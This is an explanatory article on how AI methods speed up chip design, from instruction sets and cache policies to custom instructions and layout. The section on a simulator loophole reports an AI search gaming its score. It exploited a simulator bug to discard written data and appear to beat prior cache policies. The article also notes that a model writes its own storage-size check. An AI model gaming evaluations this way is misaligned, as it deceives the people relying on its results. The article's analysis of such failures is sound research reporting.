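# Can AI Speed Up Each Layer of Chip Design, from Instruction Sets to Physical Layout?

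## What are the layers of a chip, and what would it mean to speed them up?

A chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon that carries transistors and the wires joining them. The largest now hold hundreds of billions of transistors. Engineers cannot draw that many one at a time, so they design in layers. They decide which commands a processor will accept, how its parts will carry out those commands, which logic gates make up the parts, and where every gate and wire sits on the silicon. Electronic design automation (EDA) software took over much of the work in the lower layers decades ago. Machine learning spread through these tools in the 2010s, and language models have since begun to write hardware code and run the tools.

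"Speeding up" a chip can mean shortening its design time or improving its quality. Design time is the calendar time or engineer hours from the first specification to tape-out, when the finished layout goes to the factory. Chip quality is the power, performance and area (PPA) of the finished design. A tool can shorten design time without improving the chip.

### A multiply-and-add unit on its way to the factory

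One example is a unit that computes a × b + c. Neural networks and graphics programs use this operation heavily, and the unit is small enough to follow through every layer.

Work starts when people write a specification in ordinary prose. It gives the number format, the rounding rules, the speed the unit must reach, and the power and area it may use.

The architects then decide whether the instruction set should include a single command for the operation. Arm's reference entry, *FMADD*, defines one that multiplies the values in two registers (small storage slots inside the processor), adds a third and writes the result to a destination register. RISC-V, an open instruction set, has an equivalent. Its *"F" Extension for Single-Precision Floating-Point* specifies 32 registers of 32 bits each and arithmetic that follows the IEEE 754-2008 standard. The command's published format uses five bits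 for each of four register names and three for the rounding mode, which takes up 23 of the instruction's 32 bits (RISC-V, 2024). The encoding has room for few commands that use so many bits, and once compilers emit one, later processors have to keep supporting it. Human architects make the choice, using compilers and simulators to help measure what a new command would gain.

The next layer, microarchitecture, is how the hardware carries out the command. *FPMax* (2016), a study of floating-point units in a 28-nanometre process, compares two arrangements. A fused unit merges the addition into the multiplier's internal summing, while a cascade unit puts an adder after a multiplier. The cascade takes longer from start to finish but lets a running total feed the next addition sooner. On the floating-point programs of the SPEC benchmark suite, a five-stage cascade cut the average wait of a dependent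 operation by 37% compared with a five-cycle fused unit that had a shortcut for unrounded results, and by 57% compared with one that didn't. For graphics-type work, where plenty of independent operations can fill the waiting time, the fused units used area more efficiently. The better design depends on the programs, and engineers find it by simulating candidates and using judgement.

They then write register-transfer-level (RTL) code, usually in Verilog, to describe what the unit's logic does in each clock cycle. Alternatively, they write C-like code, and a high-level synthesis (HLS) tool converts it to RTL. From this point on, verification continues alongside design. Engineers write tests and look for bugs, while simulators run the RTL on test inputs and compare the results with the specification.

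Logic synthesis turns RTL into a netlist, the list of gates and their connections. Engineers supply a target clock speed and a library of standard cells, which are small ready-made gate layouts, and the tool picks the cells. The tool can also move registers. Ariane, a RISC-V processor core, has a multiplier with two pipeline stages, and its designers relied on the synthesis tool to move the register between the stages to a suitable point in the logic, according to *The Cost of Application-Class Processing* (2019).

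Software does nearly all the work below the netlist. VLSIDA's *OpenROAD Flow Scripts (ORFS) and OpenROAD* lists the steps for one open-source set of tools. Floorplanning sets the area and proportions of the layout and places the macros (large ready-made blocks such as memories) and the power wiring. Global placement gives each standard cell a rough position, another pass resizes cells and adds buffers to meet timing requirements, and detailed placement fixes the final positions. Clock tree synthesis builds the branching network that carries the clock signal to every register at nearly the same moment. Global routing assigns the remaining wires to corridors, and detailed routing draws their exact paths. Engineers choose the settings, and on large chips they often position the macros themselves.

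Sign-off comes next, at the end of OpenROAD's flow. The tool extracts parasitics, the unwanted resistance and capacitance of the actual wires. It then checks the timing and the factory's geometric rules a last time and adds dummy metal to make the chip easier to manufacture. Engineers decide how to handle failures, and if a path is too slow, they may have to go back and change the RTL. When everything passes, they send the layout to the factory as a GDSII file.

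An OpenROAD tutorial uses one command to run this whole sequence, from RTL to layout, on a small RISC-V processor named Ibex. Below the RTL, an AI method therefore competes with other software and hardly at all with hand drawing, so the size of any gain depends on how good that software was.

### Sixty years of automation

By 1966, James Koford and colleagues at IBM were capturing circuit designs on graphical displays and automatically converting them into mask patterns, according to the Computer History Museum's *1966* page. Koford then moved to Fairchild, where a group wrote place-and-route software for gate arrays and standard cells. Early on, the motive was to shorten design time. The museum's *1967* page describes turnaround times of years when some products sold for a single season.

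Logic synthesis arrived in the 1980s. *Coping with the Complexity of Microprocessor Design at Intel* (Gelsinger, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2016) is an insiders' account of chip design at the company. For the 386, a chip of 275,000 transistors, Intel placed standard cells with TimberWolf, a program that uses simulated annealing. It moves cells at random, keeps the moves that improve the layout, and accepts some bad ones early on to avoid getting stuck. The 486 had 1.2 million transistors, and designing it the old way would have taken far more people than the hundred or so on the team. Intel automated the path from RTL to layout for the control logic, but the team still drew the datapath, the part that does the arithmetic, by hand for density and speed. A multiply-and-add unit in that chip would have been drawn by hand, and even the Pentium of 1993 had a hand-crafted floating-point datapath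 beside synthesised controls.

Automation at Intel spread from layout to circuits to logic but did not reach the top layers. Gelsinger and colleagues observe that RTL remained the entry point and that no higher-level synthesis had emerged for processors. AI has the least existing software to outperform or build on in these upper layers.

*The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (Zang, Song and colleagues, 2025) divides the history of chip design into stages. In its account, purely manual layout lasted until the 1980s, which is late given what Fairchild's software could do, and an era of algorithms followed. In the next stage, from 2018 to 2023, models predicted outcomes or tuned settings while a person ran the tools. In its current stage, AI runs the tools and a person supervises.

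### Less time, or a better chip

High-level synthesis (HLS) is the best-documented case of a method that shortens design time but lowers the quality of the result. *Are We There Yet?* (Lahti, Sjövall et al., 2018) collected 46 papers that built the same applications with both HLS and hand-written RTL. On average, HLS took 32% of the development time, and the resulting circuits reached 47% of the performance and used 41% more basic logic. These averages come from different subsets of the applications (25 for time, 46 for performance, 92 for logic), and the results vary widely. HLS matched or beat hand-written RTL on performance in 39% of cases. Nearly all the circuits ran on FPGAs, chips whose logic the user can reconfigure after manufacture, so the figures may not carry over to custom silicon.

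*Low-level optimizations in high-level HDLs* (2026) compared more than a thousand synthesised circuits and also found that hand-written Verilog produced better circuits, with less stored state and simpler logic, than Clash, a higher-level hardware language. The paper suggests starting in the higher-level language and rewriting only the parts that need it. This is expected to save time, but the paper did not measure engineers' hours.

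Intel made the opposite trade with its hand-drawn datapaths, accepting a longer design time to get higher quality. Occasionally one decision improves both design time and quality. In the early 1980s, Patterson and Sequin argued in *RISC I* that with a small set of simple instructions, most instructions would finish in one clock cycle, the cycle would stay short, and the processor would be much quicker to design.

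Design teams can also use the time they save to improve the chip. Lahti and colleagues note that an HLS user can try several pipelining and loop arrangements in hours, whereas each would require substantial rewriting in RTL. A claim that AI "accelerates" design should therefore specify whether the team shipped earlier or spent the extra weeks on a better chip. DARPA, the American defence research agency, set targets for both time and quality in its IDEA programme, which funded OpenROAD. The programme aimed for layout in 24 hours with no human in the loop and, in OpenROAD's words, "zero loss" of power, performance and area.

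### Where a processor's speed comes from

For the performance part of chip quality, a short formula connects the layers:

run time = instructions × cycles per instruction × cycle time

If a program executes 10⁹ instructions on a processor that averages one cycle per instruction, and each cycle lasts 0.5 nanoseconds, the program takes 10⁹ × 1 × 0.5 ns = 0.5 seconds. Architects often use the reciprocal of cycles per instruction, which is instructions per cycle (IPC).

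Suppose a tenth of those instructions are additions that directly follow a multiplication, and a new multiply-and-add command combines each pair into one instruction. The instruction count falls to 0.9 × 10⁹ and the run time to 0.45 seconds. But if the larger circuit needed for the new command lengthens the cycle to 0.56 ns, the run time is 0.504 seconds, slightly longer than it was without the command.

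The middle factor can change while the program stays the same. In *RVCoreP-32IM* (2020), a RISC-V processor for FPGAs, the same multiply instruction occupies the execution stage for 18 cycles with an iterative multiplier and 2 cycles with the FPGA's built-in multiplier blocks. If one instruction in a hundred is a multiplication and all others take one cycle, the average is 1.17 cycles per instruction with the iterative multiplier and 1.01 with the built-in blocks. At 0.5 ns per cycle, the program above would take 0.585 or 0.505 seconds, respectively.

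| Layer | Factor it mainly changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction set | Instructions | One command replaces a multiply and an add |
| Microarchitecture | Cycles per instruction, and cycle time | Caches and predictors reduce waiting; more pipeline stages leave less logic in each cycle |
| RTL and logic synthesis | Cycle time | Fewer or faster gates between two registers |
| Placement, clock and routing | Cycle time | Shorter wires, a more even clock |

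Synthesis and layout tools have to preserve what the RTL does in each cycle, so AI in those layers can shorten run time only by allowing a faster clock. It can also save power and area, which the formula leaves out. Improving one factor in the formula can worsen another. When engineers at Digital Equipment Corporation compared a complex instruction set with a simple one, the complex set needed about 75% as many instructions but five to six times as many cycles for each, so the simple design was roughly four times as fast.

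### Four kinds of AI method, and the score each one needs

To avoid running slow tools on every design, engineers train a statistical model, often a neural network, on a tool's past runs. The model then estimates the tool's result for a new design in a fraction of the time. An early use was in high-level synthesis (HLS). *Machine Learning for Electronic Design Automation* (2021) reports that going from source code to a finished FPGA configuration takes hours per design, so engineers can't try every combination of settings.

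In reinforcement learning, a program makes a series of choices, receives a reward based on the outcome, and adjusts itself to favor choices that led to high rewards. Google's AlphaChip uses this method to place macros one at a time, but researchers dispute whether it beats existing placement software.

In evolutionary LLM search, a large language model rewrites code, an evaluator scores each version, and the best versions become the starting points for the next round. The model need not learn anything, because the improvements accumulate in the code. REvolution, a 2025 system listed by Zang and colleagues, measures its success by gains in power, performance and area.

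An LLM agent works more like an engineer, running a tool, reading the output and trying again. In the repair systems that Zang and colleagues survey, a fast loop uses compiler messages to fix syntax errors in the RTL, and a slow loop uses simulation to find errors in the code's behavior.

All four methods depend on a score. A predictor learns from past scores, reinforcement learning and evolutionary search try to raise them, and an agent needs some measure of whether its last change helped. The speed of scoring determines how many designs can be tried. If a tool run takes three hours, one machine can score eight designs a day, while a predictor that takes one second can score 86,400. The score also has to reflect the design's real quality, because a search can raise the score while making the design worse in ways the score doesn't measure. If the score rewards only a low gate count, the search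 may return a circuit with few gates but long, slow wires, or one that gives wrong answers.

A rough score can still be useful for ranking designs. *HLStrans* (2025) describes two versions of a nearest-neighbour search program for an FPGA. The HLS tool estimated that they would take 2,097,324 and 508,479 cycles, or 7.0 and 1.7 milliseconds at the 300 MHz clock. The paper gives end-to-end run times of roughly 17 and 3.2 milliseconds, which presumably include work outside the cycle estimate. The estimates rank the two versions correctly, but the run times are about twice as long as estimated.

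Accurate scores take longer to get as a design nears manufacture because its physical details are settled late. A simulator can count cycles before any gate exists. Synthesis produces the gates but not the wires, so the tools have to estimate wire delay. Placement improves the estimate by fixing the distances between cells, but extraction software can compute each wire's resistance and capacitance only after routing. The time for these steps also adds up. An engineer who changes one line of the multiply-and-add unit's Verilog gets a trustworthy cycle time only after rerunning synthesis, placement, clock-tree synthesis, routing and extraction, and a measurement on real silicon comes months after tape-out.

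## Can AI invent better processor architectures?

Search programs can test microarchitecture ideas in a simulator, without waiting for synthesis or layout. Some searches only tune a known design, keeping its structure and looking for better values for parameters such as cache size or the number of arithmetic units. Others try to invent a mechanism, such as a table that records something earlier designs ignored, with a rule for using it. Automated search was mostly tuning until language models could write the simulator code for a new mechanism.

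### Tuning AI accelerators

Researchers have tuned neural-network accelerators automatically for years. ConfuciuX (2020) used reinforcement learning to assign hardware resources. HASCO and Spotlight used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the designs tried so far and uses it to pick the next one. According to *Beacon* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), such methods often need thousands of evaluations. That is too many for an accelerator made of several different chiplets (small chips that share a package), where one simulation takes tens of minutes.

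Beacon uses LLM agents to tune these accelerators in fewer trials. For each chiplet, it chooses among eight sizes of arithmetic array, six buffer sizes and two dataflows, which determine which data stay in place during a calculation. This gives 96 options per chiplet and about 7 × 10¹⁵ combinations for eight chiplets, before counting shared settings such as memory bandwidth. The older methods learn mainly from a design's final score, whereas Beacon's agents also read the simulator's detailed report. One agent finds the parts of the workload that limit the design's performance, another diagnoses the cause, and a third proposes a hardware change. In a small example with 324 possible designs, the language model reached the best one on its 5th evaluation and Bayesian optimisation on its 86th.

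Li and colleagues gave every method 100 evaluations. They scored each design by multiplying its latency, energy and monetary cost, with a penalty for missing the target computing capacity, so lower scores are better. At three sizes of accelerator, Beacon's best design scored 79.1%, 77.0% and 25.1% lower than the best design from random search, Bayesian optimisation or reinforcement learning. Multiplying the three measures makes these gains look large, since a design with 41% lower latency, energy and cost would score 79% lower. The older methods also had far fewer trials than they often need, and all the results come from simulation. Simulation took three-quarters of Beacon's running time on the middle-sized accelerator, so a method that needs fewer simulations can still shorten design time.

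### How ArchAgent searches for new cache logic

Beacon can only propose designs from a grid of options that people laid out beforehand. *ArchAgent* (Gupta, Jain and colleagues, 2026) lets language models rewrite the logic itself, starting with cache replacement.

A cache is a small, fast memory that holds copies of data the processor may soon need again. When the cache is full and new data arrive, a rule called the cache replacement policy determines which block of data, or line, to evict. A common policy, least recently used (LRU), evicts the line that has gone unused for longest. The ideal policy would evict the line whose next use is furthest in the future, but hardware can only guess which line that is. Mockingjay, a policy from 2022, learns how soon lines fetched by a particular instruction tend to be needed again and uses this to choose which line to evict. People have worked on this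 problem for decades, and new policies typically beat the previous best by only 1–3%.

ArchAgent is an evolutionary LLM search built on AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's tool for evolving code. It prompts the model to act as an expert computer architect and win the Cache Replacement Championship, a research competition. The prompt also includes earlier policies, notes from the literature and a description of the simulator. The new policy must be possible to build in hardware and may store at most 48 KB of its own data, about 2% of the size of the 2 MB cache it manages in the single-core tests.

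The search starts from Mockingjay's source code. Two Gemini models, one fast and one slower but better at reasoning, write modified versions in C++. ArchAgent compiles each version into ChampSim, a simulator that replays recorded lists of instructions, called traces, and counts the cycles they take. For single-core designs, it scores each version by dividing its IPC on each program by the IPC under LRU and taking the geometric mean of these ratios. If a policy raised IPC by 20% on one program and left another unchanged, its score would be √(1.2 × 1.0), or about 1.095. High-scoring versions are used in the next prompts.

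ChampSim can take more than 12 hours to simulate a billion instructions on one core, and some four-core runs take two to four days. Gupta and colleagues therefore scored candidates in the single-core search on at most 100 million instructions, so that each run would finish within an hour, and reran the promising ones for a billion. Some results from the short runs did not hold up in the long ones. *CACHEFORGE* (2026), which compares 10,687 generated policies, found that runs of 100 million and a billion instructions ranked them the same way, so short runs may be more reliable in some set-ups than in others.

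The storage limit was harder to check than the score because a C++ program does not show directly how many bits of memory its hardware version would need. The models also occasionally ignored instructions. ArchAgent could automatically discard programs with too many lines of code, but the team still had to check by hand that a policy fitted its storage budget and that engineers could build it.

### Two days for one gain, 18 for another

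In 18 days, ArchAgent produced a policy for SPEC 2006, a benchmark suite that architects have used for years. On a single core with prefetching (fetching data before the program needs it), this policy, Policy31, beat LRU by 8.0%. Mockingjay beat LRU by 7.0%, so Policy31 improved on Mockingjay by 0.9%. Without prefetching, the improvement over Mockingjay was 0.7%.

The gain was much larger on traces from Google's data centres, and the search took only two days. A policy named Policy62 beat LRU by 8.2% on four cores with prefetching, while SHiP, the best earlier policy, beat it by 2.9%. Gupta and colleagues report the difference, 5.3%. Part of this large gain comes from weak competition, since Mockingjay did 9.5% worse than LRU on these programs, which have deeper chains of function calls and switch between tasks more often than SPEC programs do. The final tests also used the same 11 workloads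 as the search, over longer stretches, so they show that AI can quickly fit a policy to known programs, but not how well Policy62 would do on others.

The ArchAgent team asked the creators of earlier policies how long development had taken, excluding time spent writing papers. They compared each policy's improvement with its development time and concluded that ArchAgent was "3-5× faster than humans". The figure is rough because it relies on the creators' estimates. For ArchAgent, it counts only the search's running time, not the work of building the system and checking its output. The comparison supports a claim about calendar time for one component, but it doesn't measure how many engineer hours the method saves.

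### Are the designs new?

Policy31 changes Mockingjay's logic in several places. A two-bit counter on each line records how often the processor has used it, and heavily used lines become harder to evict. The cache also admits new lines less readily when it is missing often. In tests that added the mechanisms one at a time, these two together provided 0.8%.

Policy62 differs more from its starting point, because the search removed Mockingjay's main components and arrived at something close to SHiP. The search also added short tags to the prediction table to stop different instructions from overwriting each other's records. Policy62's predictor learns at every access, while SHiP's learns only when a line leaves the cache. Another policy from the project, Policy61, uses the path by which a program reached an instruction, an idea that researchers had already published for other designs.

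These changes go beyond tuning because they alter the logic, but most of the ideas in them are familiar. In Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas*, Sagar Karandikar, one of ArchAgent's creators, called the results a "first sign of life" for language models designing new logic. He added that people still guided the model and did much of the high-level thinking.

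*Agentic Architect* (Kypriotis, Moiras and colleagues, 2026) also found mostly new combinations of known mechanisms when it evolved caches, prefetchers and branch predictors (circuits that predict which path a program will take). A cache search that started from plain LRU kept rediscovering Mockingjay's way of ranking lines, so the researchers banned that method in the prompt. The next search ranked lines by how many cycles keeping each one would save. The resulting policy beat Mockingjay by 1.4% on one core and 1.7% on four. On programs the search had never used, it beat LRU by 4.0% on one core, compared with Mockingjay's 1.7%. That lead came from Google's traces, and without them Mockingjay was slightly ahead.

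*ArchEval v0.5* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents working as computer architects, found little evidence that agents discovered new mechanisms in the design tasks it audited. Most improvements came from combining human design patterns and lightly adjusting them. Only one submission used mechanisms that matched no textbook policy, and the paper presents it as an example of why novelty is not enough without good judgement about performance. Combining known parts can still produce a better processor, because the parts compete for storage and memory bandwidth and people have time to test only a few arrangements.

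### Prefetchers at three cache levels

*ArchAgent* had to design one policy for one cache. *ArchAgent v2* (Gonzalez, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tackled the Fourth Data Prefetching Championship, which allows a separate prefetcher at each of three levels: a small cache next to the core, a larger second-level cache, and the last-level cache before main memory.

The levels affect one another. If the first prefetcher fetches further ahead, the second receives a different stream of requests, and a change that used to help it may now overload the path to memory. Evolving all three together also creates an enormous number of combinations, and each evaluation can take 12 hours or more. The original ArchAgent struggled to make progress under these conditions.

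The new version therefore evolved the first-level prefetcher while leaving the other two unchanged. The team started at this level, the closest to the core, because the human champion had also gained most there. When progress slowed, the system froze the best result and moved to the second level, then did the same for the last. Further searches adjusted all three prefetchers together, at first on single-core tests and later on four-core tests as well.

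It also checked storage automatically. Each candidate contains a function that reports its size in bytes, and the evaluator rejects anything above 32 KB at the first level, 128 KB at the second or 256 KB at the last. This check is vulnerable because the language model writes the function along with the rest of the code. The team used other language models to check that it updated the size correctly, and a person checked the final design. That design came close to the limit at every level, using 31.1, 110.0 and 230.3 KB.

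Within two months, ArchAgent v2 had produced a design that beat the competition's baseline by 3.8% and the human champion, BertiGO, by 0.3%. This result is more convincing than the gains on Google's traces in the first paper because the championship's final tests included programs that the search had not used. On one core with limited memory bandwidth, the AI design beat the baseline by 4.6%, compared with 2.6% for BertiGO, but on four cores it lost to BertiGO by about 1.5%. Four-core simulations were so slow that the search used them only in its last stage.

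A prefetcher evolved on one core can still perform well on four. Kypriotis and colleagues also evolved their first-level prefetcher on only one core, and it beat the strongest published design in their tests by 4.9% on one core and 6.7% on four, although they did not compare it with BertiGO.

The first stage of the ArchAgent v2 search evaluated over 12,000 candidates. About half contributed to an improvement, while the rest did not, for reasons such as poor performance or failure to compile. The average candidate stayed near the baseline even as the best one improved. One of the most valuable changes added a measure of how quickly the core was completing instructions, which the prefetcher used to decide how far ahead to fetch. Gonzalez and colleagues nevertheless say that the final design has limited novelty and that its strength is in combining existing ideas.

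### A loophole in the simulator

In an early run, ArchAgent produced a policy that appeared to beat Mockingjay by 3% without prefetching and 4% with it. Those margins would have been remarkable on SPEC, but the policy relied on a fault in the ChampSim simulator.

A replacement policy may decline to store incoming data, which is called bypassing. If the processor is writing new values, a bypass has to send them on to main memory or they are lost. ChampSim does not support this for writes to the last-level cache, and relies on an assertion, a check that halts the program if such a bypass occurs. The team needed the fast version of the simulator because of the long running times, but the compiler removes assertions from that version. Without the check, the policy kept useful lines in the cache and reduced memory traffic by bypassing writes, which discarded the program's data.

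Programs would have produced wrong answers on a real processor, but ChampSim could not detect the error because it replays recorded instructions without computing their results. Gupta and colleagues call this a "simulator escape". The simulator's designers expected users to act in good faith, but a search keeps any change that raises the score.

*Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026) is more optimistic about simulation. It argues that building a prototype is often unnecessary because architects broadly accept cycle-accurate simulation as sufficient validation for established kinds of digital logic. But that practice developed around designs that people wrote and understood, and it is less reliable when a search tries thousands of designs and can exploit any bug. In *CHIA*, Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested AI-written RTL more strictly. They kept the test system out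 of the model's reach and ran more than 25 trillion instructions on FPGA-based simulations of the whole processor, which execute the programs instead of replaying traces.

### Area, power and clock speed

Even a correct ChampSim result shows only a gain in IPC. The simulator gives no reliable figures for area, power or the circuit's longest delay, which limits clock speed. These omissions matter when gains are small. For example, on a processor with a 0.5 ns cycle, a policy that raised IPC by 0.9% would not make the processor faster if its extra logic lengthened the cycle by 4.5 ps.

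Cui and colleagues show that a faster clock can far outweigh a small drop in IPC. They asked an agent to shorten the slowest paths in an open-source processor core. In synthesis for a 130-nanometre process, the clock speed rose from 47 MHz to about 95 MHz while IPC fell by 3.3%, so estimated performance almost doubled. When they synthesised the same designs for a commercial 16-nanometre process, the agent's first change improved the slowest path by about 70% but none of the later ones helped, so a change that speeds up the clock in one manufacturing process may do nothing in another.

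A storage limit such as ArchAgent's 48 KB is a poor substitute for measuring the circuit. *CacheFit* (2026) found that ranking replacement policies by storage gives the wrong order once circuit-level overheads are included. It then ran an LLM search with limits on those overheads. For one high-overhead published policy, the search cut area by 58.7% and static power by 56.3% while raising IPC by 1.11%. Most of the IPC gain came from a single program, cactuBSSN. Kypriotis and colleagues excluded a trace of that program from their own searches because its sensitivity to the replacement policy disappeared in longer runs. The savings in area and power look more reliable. For SHiP++, the policy with the highest IPC in the comparison, the search reduced area by 57.6% but lowered IPC by 1.54%.

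Kypriotis and colleagues also rejected candidates whose estimated area or power exceeded the starting design's by more than 30%. Neither limit covers clock speed. Their branch predictor achieved 97.6% of the IPC of a leading human design in about a tenth of the area. A predictor is a small part of a processor, so estimated power for the whole processor fell by only 4.6%.

Frostbite, announced in November 2026, is a much more ambitious attempt that did reach layout. Architect Labs' *Introducing Frostbite* (2026) describes a processor with a new instruction set based on interaction nets, a model of computation in which every step is local and every value has exactly one owner. The company's AI systems worked on everything from the compiler to the final layout. In tests before manufacture, Frostbite delivered 4.59 times the performance per watt of an existing in-order core, which starts instructions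 in the order the program lists them. *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, 2026) gives a figure of 3.83 times for the 15 programs that the AI had not used for tuning. Most PC and server processors reorder instructions to run faster but use more power doing so, and the result does not show how Frostbite compares with them.

### Tuning a policy after manufacture

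Some numbers in a policy could remain adjustable on the finished chip. Policy31 has 13 such numbers, including the bonus for frequently used lines and the thresholds at which it changes behaviour. If the hardware let software set them, a data-centre operator could choose different values for each program.

Gupta and colleagues simulated this by letting ArchAgent change only the 13 settings, separately for each SPEC program. In less than eight days, the search raised average IPC to 2.4% above Mockingjay's (one passage of the paper gives 2.3%), with a gain of 8.1% on one trace. Tuning the settings contributed about 1.5%, more than the 0.9% gained from Policy31's new mechanisms before tuning.

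The search tuned and tested each program's settings on the same billion instructions, so the gain could shrink when the program runs on other data. An operator would also need a way to recognise which program is running and load its settings. That becomes harder when several programs share the last-level cache, because settings that suit one may slow down another.

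## Can AI design instruction sets and microcode?

The searches for better caches and prefetchers did not change the instruction set, so existing programs could run on the resulting designs without modification. A new instruction helps a program only after someone recompiles or rewrites the program to use it. Designers therefore usually add a few instructions to an existing set, for a chip that will do one kind of work. RISC-V suits this because it reserves part of its encoding for custom instructions, and the extended processor still runs ordinary RISC-V programs.

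### From a profile to a new instruction

In *MARVEL*, Kumar M, O'Mahoney and colleagues (2025) extended a small RISC-V processor to run image-recognition networks faster. They profiled the networks' code with a simulator that counted how often each instruction ran, then looked for groups of instructions that recurred. One was a multiplication followed by an addition. They defined a single instruction for the pair, which takes half as many cycles, and described it in a modelling language from which a Synopsys tool generated the Verilog. They also gave the compiler a rewrite rule that lets it use the new instruction wherever it finds c + a × b.

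The 32-bit encoding limited the instructions the team could add. A second instruction adds constants to two registers at once, which leaves only 15 bits for both constants. In the profiles, the first constant was usually small and the second larger, so the team gave them 5 and 10 bits. This split covered 67% to 100% of the relevant cases, depending on the network.

The team then added an instruction that performs all four operations, and hardware that counts loop iterations. The networks ran about twice as fast on an FPGA. The extended core used about 2% more power and 38% more lookup tables, the FPGA's basic logic elements. The paper's abstract gives an area increase of 28%.

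The possible speedup depends on how much of the run time the chosen group takes. Suppose it takes 40%, and the new instruction makes it five times faster. The other 60% takes as long as before, so the program speeds up by a factor of 1/(0.6 + 0.4/5) = 1.47. Even if the group took no time, the factor would be only 1/0.6 = 1.67.

The new circuit also takes up area. If it lengthens the clock cycle by 5%, the speedup falls to 1.47/1.05 = 1.40, and programs that never use the instruction take 5% longer. A custom instruction is therefore easier to justify on a chip that runs one program all day than on a general-purpose processor.

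### Search without a language model

Researchers were automating the choice of instructions long before language models. *ISEGEN* (2007) represents a stretch of code without branches as a graph. Each point is an operation, and each arrow shows one operation using another's result. The task is to find the part of the graph that would save the most time if it were made into a single instruction.

That part can have no more inputs than the processor can read from its registers at once, and no more outputs than it can write to them at once. It must also be convex, meaning that no path leaves it, passes through an outside operation and comes back. Otherwise the instruction would need an input that depends on its own unfinished result.

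Many groups can satisfy these rules. In *Automatic Microarchitecture-Aware Custom Instruction Design for RISC-V Processors*, Rezunov, Zurstraßen and colleagues (2025) counted 6,775 such groups in a program that computes SHA-256 hashes when they allowed three inputs and one output. Allowing a second output raised the number to 790,357. Earlier researchers chose among such groups with integer programming, genetic algorithms, ant colony optimisation (which imitates how ants find short paths) and, more recently, reinforcement learning.

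Rezunov and colleagues' own tool, CIDRE, lists every permitted group of operations, merges duplicates and ranks them by the cycles they would save. If a group of four one-cycle operations runs a million times, replacing it with a one-cycle instruction saves three million cycles. CIDRE then synthesises a processor with the best candidate to find its clock speed, and drops the instruction if a slower clock cancels the gain.

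The team tested CIDRE on eight small programs and generated eight instructions for each. With three inputs and two outputs allowed, speedups ranged from 1.32 to 2.47. Across all settings, the area grew by 11.3% on average and always by less than 24%, while the clock cycle lengthened by up to 4.9%. With two inputs and one output, an image-processing program became about 1% slower because the instructions saved almost no cycles and the clock slowed.

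These speedups are estimates that assume the processor completes one instruction per cycle and the new instructions replace the chosen groups wherever they occur, but CIDRE has no compiler to make these replacements. In *ARISE*, Hager-Clukas, van Kempen and Wallentowitz (2025) did recompile their test programs with the instructions their tool had generated. The programs executed 7.39% fewer instructions on average, and a matrix multiplication executed 24.2% fewer. One program's code grew because the compiler's use of the new instructions left fewer opportunities to compress other instructions.

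ARISE and CIDRE search differently, so the gap between their results does not measure the compiler's effect alone. ARISE allows only one output and takes the first combination of instructions that fits. Hager-Clukas and colleagues did not measure cycles, area or energy, so their result does not establish a speedup. Neither tool uses a language model.

### LACE

Language models have so far been more useful for building custom instructions than for choosing them. *LACE* (Zheng, Qin and colleagues, 2026) starts with a person's description of an instruction in ordinary English. One LLM agent breaks the description into basic operations, such as reading a register or writing a result. A second turns these into a list of changes for a particular processor, and others document the processor, find the relevant code and edit the Verilog.

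The search agents are necessary because a processor's code can be too long for a model to read at once. One core in the same family as those tested takes up more than 243,000 tokens (the units of text a model reads), while many models of the time could take in only 128,000. After each edit, a simulator checks the code for errors and another agent suggests corrections. LACE also uses riscv-formal, which checks mathematically whether instructions behave as specified. LACE runs this tool on the original processor and again after the change, to detect whether the change broke any existing instructions.

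The team used LACE to try to add five instructions to each of four open-source cores. The instructions rotated bits, jumped to an address stored in memory, looked up a value in an encryption table, loaded several values from memory, and calculated a sine and cosine. The team ran LACE nine times for each pairing of instruction and core, and 72.8% of the runs produced a design that passed all the checks. Every bit-rotation run succeeded, but only about half of the sine-and-cosine runs did.

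The baseline was GPT-4o, the model LACE uses, with the same target files and examples but without the agents. It succeeded only at bit rotation, in 22% of runs on one core and 11% on two others. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models would probably do better with or without the agents.

In 13 of the 20 combinations, the new instruction increased the core's area by 10% or less. The sine-and-cosine unit added between 14% and 69%, depending on the core. Clock speeds after synthesis fell by at most 8%. On one core, Zheng and colleagues compared these results with those of SCAIE-V, an extension framework built by human experts. The area was similar for most instructions, but the encryption lookup reduced the clock speed by 7% with LACE and 2% with SCAIE-V.

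LACE might shorten design time, since adding an instruction to a new core normally requires an engineer who knows that core well. But Zheng and colleagues did not measure the hours saved or whether the five instructions made any program faster. They leave the speed measurements and compiler changes for future work.

### Microcode

Microcode is a stored program that some processors use to carry out complex instructions as a series of simpler steps. For example, an x86 instruction that copies a block of memory can become a loop of loads, stores and address updates. Simple instructions such as additions usually bypass microcode, so improving microcode would do little for most programs. Microcode is most closely associated with x86, but some processors with simpler instruction sets also used it, including the ARM1 and Intel's i960, according to *Reverse Engineering x86 Processor Microcode* (2019).

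Chipmakers can patch microcode after they sell a processor. The original microcode is in read-only memory on the chip, but a small writable memory can override parts of it. The computer's firmware or operating system loads the update each time the machine starts. Intel used such updates in 2018 to add defences against Spectre, an attack that exploits branch prediction.

Processor makers encrypt microcode updates and publish little about their format, partly because readable code would reveal details of the processor's internal design to competitors. Modern processors accept only updates that carry the maker's digital signature, because an attacker could otherwise change what an instruction does.

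*Reverse Engineering x86 Processor Microcode* suggests that microcode updates could add special instructions to speed up particular programs. Unlike the adjustable cache settings discussed earlier, this would change the instruction set. But an update cannot add circuits, so a multiply-and-add instruction in microcode would have to use the chip's existing multiplier and adder. It would probably save much less time than a dedicated unit.

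Hardly anyone has published machine-learning work on microcode. *Mitigating the Memory Bottleneck with Machine Learning-Driven and Data-Aware Microarchitectural Techniques* (2026) reviews the use of machine learning inside processors, with examples from memory scheduling, caches, branch prediction, address translation and prefetching, but not microcode. One likely reason is that outside researchers cannot easily write new microcode for a modern processor or simulate its effect, so they have no way to score the candidates in an automated search. Intel and AMD could run such a search.

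### Software tied to old instruction sets

The main obstacle to an entirely new instruction set is the lack of software for it. A compiled program consists of commands from one instruction set, and a processor with a different set cannot run it directly. Customers want processors that run their existing software, and developers write for processors that customers already own, so even a much better design can fail to find buyers.

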